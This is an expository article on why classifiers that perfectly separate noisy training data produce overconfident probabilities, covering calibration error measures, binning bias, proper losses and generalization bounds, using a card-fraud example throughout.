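# Why classifiers that separate their training data give miscalibrated probabilities

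## Probabilities, separable data and margins

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as an email, and outputs the probability that the input has a certain label. In binary classification there are two labels, 1 and 0, which may stand for "spam" and "not spam". Developers fit the classifier to a training set, which consists of inputs whose labels they already know, and then apply it to new inputs. A classifier that fits every label in the training set may well pick the right label for most new inputs, but its probabilities can be badly wrong, usually because they are too close to 0 or 1.

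Suppose a bank labels legitimate card payments 1 and fraudulent ones 0. In one group of payments, 90% are legitimate, and nothing in the bank's records distinguishes them from the fraudulent ones. A classifier gives every payment in this group a 0.999 probability of being legitimate. Predicting label 1 for the whole group is the most accurate rule possible, and it is right 90% of the time. But the probability is wrong, because it implies one fraud per thousand payments when the bank will find about a hundred.

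When the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the bank needs the probability as well as the label. Elkan observed in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that refusing a large payment can be rational even if it is most likely legitimate. If approving a fraud costs 20 times as much as refusing a good customer, the bank should approve a payment only when the probability that it is legitimate is above 20/21, or about 0.95. It should therefore refuse the payment if it uses the true probability of 0.9, but it would approve it if it used the classifier's 0.999.

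### True probabilities, scores and log loss

The true conditional probability η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 given the input x. For the payments above, η(x) = 0.9. η(x) is a property of the population, meaning all possible inputs and labels, and does not depend on the classifier. A single labelled example is not enough to determine η(x), because its label only records whether that one payment was fraudulent.

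The best possible decision rule picks label 1 wherever η(x) is above one half. Its error rate is the Bayes error, which Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) call the Bayes risk in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* and define as the lowest error rate over all rules. At each input, the rule's probability of error is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), so the Bayes error is 0.1 for the payments. It would be 0.25 in a population where half the inputs had η(x) = 0.9 and half had η(x) = 0.6. This error comes from noise in the labels, so more training data cannot reduce it. The error rate is a coarse test of a probability because it depends only on whether the probability is on the correct side of one half, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. Forecasts of 0.51, 0.9 and 0.999 for the payments would all have the same error rate.

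Much of the theory concerns linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant, which gives a score s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. It predicts label 1 if the score is positive and label 0 if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score used in this way is called a logit. Logits of 0, 2.2 and 6.9 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999.

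A classifier can be right about labels and wrong about probabilities. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by about 3.1 raises a probability of 0.9 to 0.999, but every score keeps its sign, so the boundary and the decisions stay the same. The overall size of the weights therefore affects how extreme the probabilities are but not the decisions, which depend on the weights' direction.

Training usually minimizes the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual label. (Logistic regression is a linear classifier with a sigmoid, trained on log loss.) A forecast of 0.999 has a loss of 0.001 if the payment is legitimate and 6.9 if it is a fraud. On new payments, where one in ten is a fraud, its average loss is 0.692, barely better than the 0.693 from forecasting 0.5 every time. Forecasting the true probability of 0.9 gives the lowest possible average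 loss, 0.325. Training penalizes the forecast of 0.999 heavily only if the training data includes frauds that the classifier cannot fit.

### Why a noisy population can give a separable sample

A training set is separable if some linear classifier labels all of it correctly. For example, if a single feature has label 0 at positions 1 and 2 and label 1 at positions 4 and 7, any cut between 2 and 4 separates the four examples. The margin of a cut is the smallest distance from a training point to the boundary, counted as positive when the point is on the correct side. A cut at 2.5 has a margin of 0.5, and a cut at 3 has a margin of 1, the largest available, so the cut at 3 is the maximum-margin classifier. With more features, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the maximum-margin separator as the one that keeps the examples farthest from the boundary once the weights have been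 rescaled to length 1. Without the rescaling, multiplying the weights by a large number would increase the margin. Bartlett and colleagues, among others, use "margin" for the unscaled quantity, which is the label (as +1 or −1) times the score.

If we add a fifth example with label 0 at position 5, no cut separates the labels, and the cut at 3 has a margin of −2. But if each example also has a second feature u, unrelated to the label, that happens to be 1 for the new example and 0 for the other four, then the score x − 3 − 3u classifies all five correctly. The feature u makes the sample separable by accident and doesn't help classify new inputs.

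Such accidents become certain when there are enough features. A model is overparameterized if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, say 2,000 weights for 1,000 examples. As long as no example's features are a weighted sum of the features of the others, some choice of weights makes every example's score exactly equal to its label, written as +1 or −1, whatever the labels are. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. In their setting the population is not separable, because both labels are possible at any given input. The training set is still separable because it contains each input only once, with one label.

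Separability does not even require as many features as examples. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways of labelling n points in d dimensions that a linear boundary through the origin can reproduce. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the formula for points without special alignments:

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. For four points in the plane this gives 8 of the 16 possible labellings. The fraction is 1 as long as n is no larger than d, and it is exactly one half at n = 2d, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives. Large samples have a sharp threshold there. If the labels are coin flips, the data are almost surely separable when there is more than one feature for every two examples, and almost surely not when there are fewer.

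Even fewer features are enough to separate the payments. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives the threshold for normally distributed features and labels that may be unbalanced. If every label is 1 with probability 0.9, whatever the features, the threshold is about 0.255 features per example. In the paper's simulations, with 4,000 examples in each data set and 50 data sets for each setting, no data set was separable below a ratio of 0.24, and every data set was separable above 0.28. So with 4,000 payments and about 1,150 meaningless features, a linear classifier can separate all of the roughly 400 frauds from the other payments, even though η(x) is 0.9 everywhere. The threshold is lower still when the features do predict the label.

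When the number of features is fixed, chance separability quickly becomes rare as the number of examples grows. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that, for labels that follow a logistic model, the probability of a separable sample falls exponentially in the number of examples. This is because, for m examples at inputs where each possible label has probability at least δ, a linear classifier in d dimensions can produce only on the order of m^(d+1) labellings. Each labelling has probability at most (1 − δ)^m, which shrinks much faster than the number of labellings grows.

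Candès and Sur recall the classical result that log loss has a best-fitting set of weights exactly when the two classes overlap. On separable data, scaling up a separator always lowers the training loss, so the weights can grow without limit. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a classifier with very large weights is nearly a step function. Its outputs are close to 0 or 1 even where the label is uncertain.

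Interpolation is the broader notion and also covers nonlinear models. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, describes it as fitting the data exactly, even when the data are noisy. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) uses a simple noise model in which each label has a fixed chance of being flipped. If that chance is 0.1, a training set of 1,000 examples contains about 100 flipped labels, and an interpolating predictor reproduces every label, including the flipped ones. Copying the label of the nearest training example does this, but a majority vote among the five nearest may not, because four neighbours can outvote a wrong label.

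### Right on average and right at each input

A classifier's probabilities can be accurate in two senses. The weaker sense is calibration, which requires that, among all inputs given the probability p, a share p has the label 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and that share. The stricter sense requires the prediction at every input x to equal η(x), and probability error is the average squared gap between the two.

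A constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still give every payment the wrong probability. Suppose that three quarters of payments have η(x) = 0.9 and the rest, from a riskier source, have η(x) = 0.1. The base rate, the overall share of legitimate payments, is then 0.7. A forecaster who ignores the source and always answers 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the payments given 0.7 are legitimate. But the forecast is off by 0.2 for the ordinary payments and by 0.6 for the risky ones, so the probability error, the mean squared difference from η(x), is 0.12. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) makes the general point that a model can be well calibrated without using all of its input.

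A classifier can be calibrated and reach the lowest possible error rate, yet give the wrong probability at every input. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) construct such a classifier in *Beyond calibration*. In their medical example, a calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. But the group may consist of one half in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

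For squared error the two senses fit together exactly. Write f(x) for the prediction and c(x) for the share of label 1 among inputs with the same prediction. Then

average of (f − η)² = average of (f − c)² + average of (c − η)².

The first term on the right is a squared form of the calibration error. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the second the grouping loss, since it comes from grouping together inputs whose true probabilities differ. Low probability error therefore guarantees good calibration, but a well-calibrated forecast can still have a large grouping loss. The distinction also matters for correcting forecasts. For the payments that all have η(x) = 0.9, the forecast of 0.999 has an error of about 0.01, all in the first term, and replacing 0.999 with 0.9 removes it. The constant forecast of 0.7 has all its error in the second term, so replacing 0.7 with another number cannot reduce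 the error.

Papers use "calibration" in different ways. Bai and colleagues use "calibration error" for the gap among inputs with the same prediction, but Wu and colleagues use it for the average squared distance from η(x), which is the probability error. The term has a third meaning in "classification-calibrated" loss, which Bartlett and colleagues define as a loss that yields a score with the right sign when minimized at each input, whether or not η(x) can be recovered from that score.

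### Overconfidence and reliability diagrams

A binary classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it picks, so a prediction of 0.1 for label 1 is a confidence of 0.9 in label 0. A classifier is overconfident at a given level if its confidence is higher than the share of its decisions at that level that are correct, and underconfident if its confidence is lower. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a classifier that predicts 0.9 for inputs of which 80% have label 1 is overconfident by 0.1. A model can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, and *CalArena* (2026) warns that miscalibration may follow complicated patterns rather than confidence being uniformly too high or too low.

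Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots the observed share of label 1 against the predicted probability. The diagram needs groups of predictions because the error of a single prediction isn't evidence about calibration. A payment with a prediction of 0.7 is off by 0.3 or 0.7, depending on its label. If seven out of ten such payments are legitimate, the predictions match the data perfectly, as Lane explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Real predictions are seldom identical, so analysts sort them into bins, for instance ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin. Lane recommends placing the point at the bin's mean prediction, since the midpoint can mislead when most predictions fall on one side of it.

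Points on the diagonal mean calibration. How to read the other points depends on which half of the diagram they are in:

| Predicted probability of label 1 | Observed share of label 1 | Position | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | above the diagonal | overconfident |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | below the diagonal | underconfident |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | above the diagonal | underconfident |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | below the diagonal | overconfident |

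Overconfidence at both ends gives a curve shallower than the diagonal, and underconfidence gives a steeper one, as the test cases in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) illustrate. Many papers on neural networks instead plot accuracy against confidence, where a point below the diagonal always means overconfidence. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore advises readers to check the axis labels.

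The payments with a prediction of 0.999 would appear at the far right edge, at a height of 0.9, about 0.1 below the diagonal. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the calibration error as the area between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by how often each prediction occurs. The gap at 0.999 therefore adds more to the error when such predictions are more common.

Reliability diagrams can mislead in two ways. First, they can depend heavily on the number of bins. When Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016, the diagram changed drastically when they used 10 or 11 bins instead of 9. The choice of bins matters less with more data. Second, errors within a bin can cancel, as Horowitz and Gal (2026) caution in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, and more data do not fix this. If a classifier gives 0.8 to two equally large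 groups of inputs whose true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9, the point lies exactly on the diagonal even though the classifier is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second.

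## How calibration error is measured and bounded

The usual measure of calibration error is the expected calibration error (ECE). With f for the prediction and c for the share of label 1 among inputs with the same prediction, as before, the error at a single level p is |p − c|. ECE averages this gap over all inputs:

ECE = average of |f − c|.

Its squared form is the average of (f − c)², and some authors report the square root of that.

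When the payments all receive 0.999, the ECE is 0.099. If the classifier instead gives 0.999 to only a tenth of the payments and is calibrated on the rest, the ECE falls to about 0.01, although the error at 0.999 is still 0.099. A low ECE can therefore hide a large error at a probability that the classifier rarely gives.

The average of a set of gaps is never larger than the square root of their average square. The squared form, in turn, is never larger than the probability error, because the two differ by the grouping loss, which cannot be negative. Together,

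ECE² ≤ average of (f − c)² ≤ average of (f − η)².

So a classifier with a probability error of 0.01 has an ECE of at most 0.1.

### Estimating ECE with bins

Real predictions are seldom identical, so the calibration curve c is unknown. Without assumptions about how c varies with the prediction, no amount of data is enough to measure expected calibration error (ECE). Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, cite an earlier proof that assuming c is continuous is not enough, because for some continuous curves every estimator stays wrong by a constant amount however much data it has.

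The usual estimate reuses the bins of a reliability diagram. For n test points in B bins,

binned ECE = sum over bins of (share of test points in the bin) × |mean prediction − share of label 1|.

Binned estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) are biased, whether the bins have equal widths or hold equal numbers of points. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) defines the bias as the difference between the expected value of the binned estimate and the true calibration error. Binning lowers the estimate, and sampling noise raises it.

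Binning can underestimate calibration error because errors within a bin can cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also show that for any choice of bins, there is a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They then took an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on the ImageNet data set, recalibrated it on 20,000 images, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 others. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but was at least twice that with finer bins.

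The upward bias comes from the absolute value, which turns chance deviations in either direction into positive gaps. For example, a classifier is perfectly calibrated in a bin where every prediction is 0.5 and the label is 1 half the time. With ten test points in the bin, however, the observed share of 1s differs from 0.5 by 0.12 on average, so the classifier appears to have an error of 0.12. With 1,000 points, the average difference is 0.013.

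The two biases oppose each other, so the binned ECE can be above or below the true value, even on average. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) bounds both parts of the error. For equal-width bins, the sampling part is at most √(2B ln 2 / n), and the binning part is at most (1 + L)/B, where L limits how steeply c can change with the prediction. Adding bins raises the first bound and lowers the second, and their sum is smallest when the number of bins is proportional to the cube root of n. The sum then shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. For 1,000 test points, ten bins and L = 1, the two bounds are 0.12 and 0.2. These worst-case bounds are too loose to show which of two classifiers is better calibrated when their measured errors differ by 0.01.

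The squared form is easier to repair. The chance part of a squared gap has a known average size, which one can estimate and subtract. For a bin with m points, mean prediction s and observed share y, the corrected term is

(s − y)² − y(1 − y)/(m − 1).

In the ten-point bin above, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.025, so the corrected estimate averages zero, as it should for a calibrated classifier. Meteorologists introduced this estimator. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a classifier with B possible outputs, the number of test points it needs grows with √B, whereas their guarantee for the uncorrected estimator requires a number that grows with B. For the absolute form, *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) noted that no unbiased estimator was known, and Berta and colleagues have since proved in *V-ECE* that none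 exists even in the simplest setting.

### Smooth calibration error and distance from calibration

ECE can also jump when predictions change only slightly, and better estimation cannot fix this. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one whose label is always 0 and one whose label is always 1. Predicting 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. Predicting 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second is arguably an improvement, but it raises the ECE from 0 to 0.499, because each predicted value now belongs to a single input whose label is certain. Binning does not fix this, because the result depends on the number of bins. If the number of equal-width bins is odd, the two predictions share a bin and the binned ECE is about 0, but if it is even, a bin boundary separates them and the binned ECE is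 about 0.5.

The distance from calibration measures how far the predictions f would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. It is the smallest average of |f − g| over all perfectly calibrated predictors g. In the example, it is at most 0.001. The distance changes gradually with the predictions, but it is hard to compute and depends on the inputs as well as the predictions and labels.

Smooth calibration error is a computable stand-in. It is the largest value of

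average of w(f) × (Y − f),

where Y is the label and w is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes by no more than the prediction does. If w were free to jump, the best choice would be +1 wherever predictions are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, and the result would be the ECE. In the example, w can differ by at most 0.002 between the predictions 0.499 and 0.501, so the smooth error is only about 0.0005.

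Up to constant factors, the true distance lies between the smooth error and its square root, so a smooth error of 0.01 is compatible with a distance anywhere from roughly 0.01 to 0.1. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure computed from predictions and labels alone can narrow this range in general, and *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) accordingly describes the smooth error as essentially the best approximation available. For analysts who want to keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the boundaries by the same random amount, computing the binned ECE, and adding the average bin width, which gives an upper bound on the distance.

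These measures still detect overconfidence. If a classifier assigns 0.999 to a group of payments and 90% are legitimate, the smooth error is 0.099, which the constant w = −1 achieves. The distance is also 0.099, because any calibrated predictor must average 0.9 and predictions that average 0.999 must differ from it by at least 0.099 on average. The jumps in ECE matter for predictors whose outputs differ by tiny amounts, not for a whole group of predictions that are wrong in the same direction.

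### Guaranteed bounds and truthful measures

Work from 2025 and 2026 has replaced the single uncertain estimate with one-sided bounds. Ciosek and colleagues give an upper bound, assuming that c never falls as the prediction rises, which is plausible for a trained classifier. They fit a step-shaped curve to part of the data, with a penalty on the total size of its jumps. The flat stretches of the curve act as bins, with boundaries determined by the data. On the rest of the data, they average the gap between the predictions and the curve, then add allowances for error in the curve and for sampling error.

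The paper also gives a method that needs no assumption about c. It adds a small random perturbation of typical size h to every prediction, which blurs c enough to limit its slope to 1/(2h), or 50 when h = 0.01. Such a limit makes estimation possible. In the paper's experiments, the perturbation barely affected the quality of the classifier.

The lower bound comes from *V-ECE*. ECE equals the average of (Y − f) times a sign, which is +1 where the prediction is too low and −1 where it is too high. Berta and colleagues fit a recalibration function to one part of the data, use it to guess these signs, and compute the average on another part. A wrong guess can only reduce the expected result, so on average the estimate never exceeds the true ECE. The recalibration function only has to get the direction of the correction right, not its size. Their benchmark used real classifiers with simulated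 labels, so the true error was known. The method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two classes and the most accurate of five for more than two.

Binned ECE can also give a dishonest forecast a lower error than an honest one. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with n cases whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. A forecaster who reports these probabilities exactly still has a binned ECE above zero, because each bin contains only some of the cases and its observed share of positives is noisy. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 puts every case into one bin, where the noise averages out. With 1,000 cases and 100 bins, the honest forecaster scores roughly 0.1 and the uninformative one roughly 0.01.

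Their fix is to add up the errors Y − f within each bin, square each sum, and divide the total of the squares by n². The expected value is then the sum of a part that honest reporting brings to zero and a noise part that doesn't depend on the reported probabilities, so honest reporting minimizes it for any choice of bins. They compared versions of an image classifier trained on different amounts of data. Reducing the number of bins from 2,000 to five reversed the relation between calibration and predictive quality under the usual ECE, but not under the corrected errors.

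### When every prediction is 0 or 1

These difficulties of measurement mostly vanish in the case that matters most here. Suppose a classifier outputs only the probabilities 0 and 1. There are then two levels. Among inputs with prediction 1, the gap |1 − c| is the share whose label is 0, which is the share of mistakes. Among inputs with prediction 0, the gap |0 − c| is the share whose label is 1, again the share of mistakes. Weighting each gap by how often the prediction occurs gives

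ECE = P(f = 1 and Y = 0) + P(f = 0 and Y = 1) = error rate.

Suppose a classifier makes 120 mistakes on 1,000 test points, split as follows:

| Prediction | Test points | Mistakes | Gap at this level | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 70 | 0.117 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 400 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.12, the same as the error rate. If the classifier fits every training label, its error rate and ECE on the training set are both zero, so it appears perfectly calibrated there.

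Any set of bins that separates predictions of 0 from predictions of 1 gives the same estimate, 0.12. Chance does not inflate this estimate, because mistakes can only raise the observed share of label 1 where the prediction is 0 and lower it where the prediction is 1, so taking the absolute value adds no bias. A single bin for all predictions, however, would greatly underestimate the error. The mean prediction is 0.6 and the share of label 1 is 0.58, so 100 of the 120 mistakes cancel and the estimate is 0.02.

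The smooth calibration error is 0.07 in this example. In general it equals the rate of the more common kind of mistake, because w can change by only 1 between the predictions 0 and 1. It therefore lies between half the error rate and the full error rate, so using it instead of ECE changes the measured calibration error by at most a factor of two.

Real classifiers seldom output exactly 0 or 1, but if every prediction is within δ of one of those values, the ECE is still within δ of the error rate. In the payments example, the predictions are 0.999 and the error rate is 0.1, so the ECE is 0.099.

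If a classifier outputs only 0s and 1s, its ECE equals its error rate on new data, which can't be lower than the Bayes error. If even the best possible classifier would get one label in ten wrong, the ECE is at least 0.1, however large the training set and however good the decision boundary. If the labels have almost no noise and the classifier is wrong once in a thousand cases, the ECE is only 0.001.

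*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) shows a neural network approaching this limit. The network learned to tell cars from trucks in 100 passes over the same 10,000 images. Early in training the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although the test error was still above 20%. After about 1,000 updates most predictions were above 0.9 and the test ECE was rising, while the test error kept falling. By the end, training error and training ECE were close to zero and the test ECE was close to the test error.

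### Calibration error as avoidable loss

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Log loss and squared error are both proper, and both split into a calibration error and a refinement error. For squared error,

average of (f − Y)² = average of (f − c)² + average of c(1 − c).

For log loss, the calibration term is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence c ln(c/f) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − f)). The refinement term is the average of −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c), the entropy that remains in the label once the prediction is known.

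Payments with a forecast of 0.999 have an average log loss of 0.692, of which 0.367 is calibration error and 0.325 is refinement error. The constant forecast of 0.7 from the example with two sources of payments has no calibration error, and its refinement error is 0.611. Of that, 0.325 would remain even if η(x) were known exactly, and the other 0.286 is the grouping loss.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, express the same split in terms of what a correction could achieve. Let g be any function that replaces one prediction with another. Then

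calibration error = loss of f − lowest loss of g(f) over all functions g.

Because the loss is proper, the best replacement for each predicted value of f is c, the true probability given that prediction. Replacing f with c removes the calibration term and leaves the refinement term, so calibration error is the part of the loss that post-processing could remove. Fitting a recalibration function on held-out data gives estimates of both terms, and Berta and colleagues use the refinement estimate to decide when to stop training.

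The measured calibration error depends heavily on the loss. The classifier with 120 mistakes has a squared error of 0.12, of which only 0.014 is calibration error. Its log loss is infinite because it gave probability zero to 120 labels that occurred. Replacing its 1s with 0.883 and its 0s with 0.125, the observed shares of positive labels, removes all of the calibration error and lowers the log loss to 0.37. The calibration error under log loss is therefore infinite. On the training set, the squared error and log loss are both zero, so the same procedure would change nothing.

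### What a small excess loss guarantees

Training minimizes a loss, so one would like to know what a low loss implies about probabilities. Wu and colleagues answer this for logistic regression with normally distributed features and labels that follow a logistic model. Excess means the amount above the lowest value that any linear classifier can reach. In the terms used here, their Proposition 2.1 reads

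excess error rate ≤ 2 √(probability error) ≤ √2 × √(excess log loss).

The inequality between error rate and probability error is proved by bounding the excess error at each input, then averaging. If f(x) and η(x) are on the same side of one half, the classifier makes the best decision and the excess error is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the classifier errs with probability max(η, 1 − η), while the best decision errs with probability min(η, 1 − η), so the excess is 2|η − ½|. This is at most 2|f − η| because one half lies between f and η. The average excess error is therefore at most twice the average of |f − η|, which is at most twice the square root of the average of (f − η)².

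The inequality between probability error and log loss follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probabilities is at least twice their squared difference. At each input, the expected log loss of f exceeds that of η by this divergence. Averaging over inputs shows that the excess log loss is at least twice the probability error. Taking square roots and multiplying by 2 completes the proof.

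Assuming a logistic model ensures that η has the lowest log loss among linear classifiers. Without this assumption, a classifier could match the log loss of the best linear classifier and still be far from η.

Because ECE is at most the square root of the probability error, the chain also bounds ECE by √(excess log loss / 2). An excess log loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees an ECE of at most 0.1 and an excess error rate of at most 0.2. The bounds do not work in reverse, so optimal decisions (an excess error rate of 0) do not guarantee accurate probabilities. For payments with a forecast of 0.999, for example, the three quantities in the chain are 0, 0.198 and 0.856.

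For an interpolating classifier whose predictions approach 0 and 1, the chain holds but gives no useful upper bound. As long as the classifier makes mistakes on new inputs, its log loss grows without limit as its predictions become more extreme, and so does the bound. A lower bound is more useful here. If f is 0 or 1, then |f − η| is at least min(η, 1 − η) at every input, so the probability error is at least the square of the Bayes error. For the payments, this lower bound is 0.01, which is also the actual probability error in the limit.

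### Local optimality

A low excess loss is more than calibration requires. The constant forecast of 0.7 is calibrated although its loss is far above the minimum. What it does satisfy is that no relabelling of its outputs would lower the loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turn this into a theorem. They define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in squared error available from replacing f with f + w(f), where the correction w changes by no more than the prediction does and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Then, for any predictor and any population,

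(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

Both bounds come from expanding a square. Adding a correction w(f) to the predictions changes the squared error by −2 × average of w(f)(Y − f) + average of w(f)². The average of w(f)(Y − f) is at most the smooth calibration error, and the last term can only increase the squared error, so no correction reduces it by more than twice the smooth error. For the lower bound, choose a function w for which the average of w(f)(Y − f) is some number β, and apply the scaled correction βw. The squared error then changes by at most −2β² + β² = −β², so it falls by at least β². Cutting off corrected predictions outside the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the error. For the payments at 0.999, lowering every prediction by 0.099 reduces the squared error by 0.0098, which is the square of the smooth error.

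A similar result holds for log loss if the corrections act on the logit and shift it by at most 4, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the link to many classes. Training therefore yields calibration when the model family can represent the corrected predictions with little added complexity. Suppose applying any such correction raises a model's complexity score by at most 1. If training minimizes squared error on the population plus λ times that score, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. Deep networks plausibly meet this condition, because an extra layer or two can represent the correction.

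Logistic regression can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, inputs with label 0 are uniform between −3 and 1, and inputs with label 1 are uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A sigmoid cannot match these steps, and even the one that minimizes the population loss is badly miscalibrated. But because logistic regression can rescale and shift its own logits, a single rescaling would not fix this minimizer's errors. If a logistic regression's logits are all several times too large, the cause is the difference between the training loss and the population loss.

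An interpolating classifier has essentially zero training loss, so no correction can meaningfully reduce it, and the classifier is locally optimal on its training set. But the theorem requires local optimality on the population, where lowering the classifier's confidence would reduce the loss substantially. Because the theorem works in both directions, it is still useful as a test. If a simple correction lowers the loss on held-out data, the classifier is miscalibrated, and the size of the reduction bounds the calibration error. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the gap between training and population loss partly explains why older image classifiers, trained to interpolate small data sets, were worse calibrated than later models trained on so much data that training and test loss nearly agree.

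### From the training set to new data

Carrell and colleagues split the problem along this line:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

This is true of any two numbers, so bounding the test ECE depends on two empirical claims about neural networks trained on log loss. The researchers say these claims hold in most natural settings but not universally. One is that the training ECE is close to zero throughout training. The other is that the gap in ECE between test and training data is no larger than the gap in error rate. Together they imply that a network with similar error rates on training and test data is well calibrated. In their experiments on images of cars and trucks, networks that reused between 500 and 10,000 images ended with a test ECE that rose in step with their test error. When a network was trained on fresh images throughout, its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05,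 even when its test error was high.

For a classifier that outputs only 0s and 1s and fits its training labels, both claims hold exactly. The training ECE is 0, and both gaps equal the test error, which is 0.12 in the example. The bound then holds with equality, but it adds no information beyond the fact that ECE equals the error rate for such a classifier.

Two lines of theory aim at guarantees that a developer could compute before seeing test data. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove that, with high probability, every predictor in a given class has

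|population smooth error − training smooth error| ≤ C₁ R (ln 2n)² + terms of order 1/√n.

Here C₁ is a constant and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well predictors in the class can match random signs attached to the data. A class that can reproduce any labelling can output 1 wherever the sign is positive and 0 elsewhere, which makes R about one half at every sample size. The bound then grows with n, but the smooth error can never exceed 1, so the bound provides no useful guarantee for such a class.

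A bound on calibration error can be informative when something restrains the predictor within its class. Futami and Nitanda analyse kernel boosting, which builds a score by adding smooth corrections one at a time. Their bound on the training error shrinks like 1/√T after T steps, while their complexity term grows like √T, so the guarantee is best after a moderate number of steps and disappears if training continues forever. The analysis assumes that some function of limited size separates the training data with margin γ. On the order of 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples, up to logarithmic factors, are then enough to keep both the smooth calibration error and the error rate at or below ε.

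This guarantee cannot extend to noisy labels. If the Bayes error is 0.1, no classifier has an error rate of 0.05, so the margin must shrink as the sample grows, and the condition on the number of examples is never met for ε = 0.05. The theorem covers populations that are themselves nearly separable. By the identity above, even a classifier that outputs only 0s and 1s has a small ECE on such populations if its error rate is small.

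Futami and Fujisawa instead measure how strongly the trained model depends on its particular training set. They consider n pairs of examples, with a coin flip for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set and which into the test set. Let I be the mutual information between the coin flips and the resulting gap in ECE, that is, how much the gap reveals about the flips. The average gap between test and training ECE is then at most

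√(8 (I + B ln 2) / n).

For networks recalibrated by reusing the training data, a related bound of the same form came to 0.144 on handwritten digits, with 4,000 training examples, and 0.087 on small photographs, with 20,000. The measured gaps were 0.006 and 0.020. With 15 bins for the digits and 27 for the photographs, the term B ln 2 alone accounts for nearly all of both bounds.

For an interpolating classifier with 1,000 training examples and ten bins, that term alone gives 0.24, twice the actual gap of 0.12 in the example. If *I* reached its maximum of n ln 2, the bound would be above 2, although ECE is never above 1. Futami and Fujisawa suggest that for models that generalize well, the training set may give a better estimate of calibration error than the test set because it is larger. But for an interpolating classifier that outputs 0s and 1s, the training-set estimate would always be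 zero.

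## Why training on separable data pushes probabilities to 0 and 1

When the training set is separable, training a linear classifier on log loss pushes its predictions towards 0 and 1, even if the labels in the population are noisy. The weights settle into a fixed direction, so the classifier's decisions settle too, but their magnitude keeps growing as long as training continues, which makes the probabilities increasingly extreme.

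### Why log loss has no minimum

Let an example's signed score m be its score if the label is 1 and minus its score if the label is 0. The classifier gets the example right when m is positive. The log loss on the example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as m rises but never reaches zero.

If a set of weights separates the data, every signed score is positive, so doubling the weights lowers the loss on every example. Separating weights therefore never minimize the loss. Weights that misclassify an example don't minimize it either, because scaling up separating weights brings the average loss arbitrarily close to zero.

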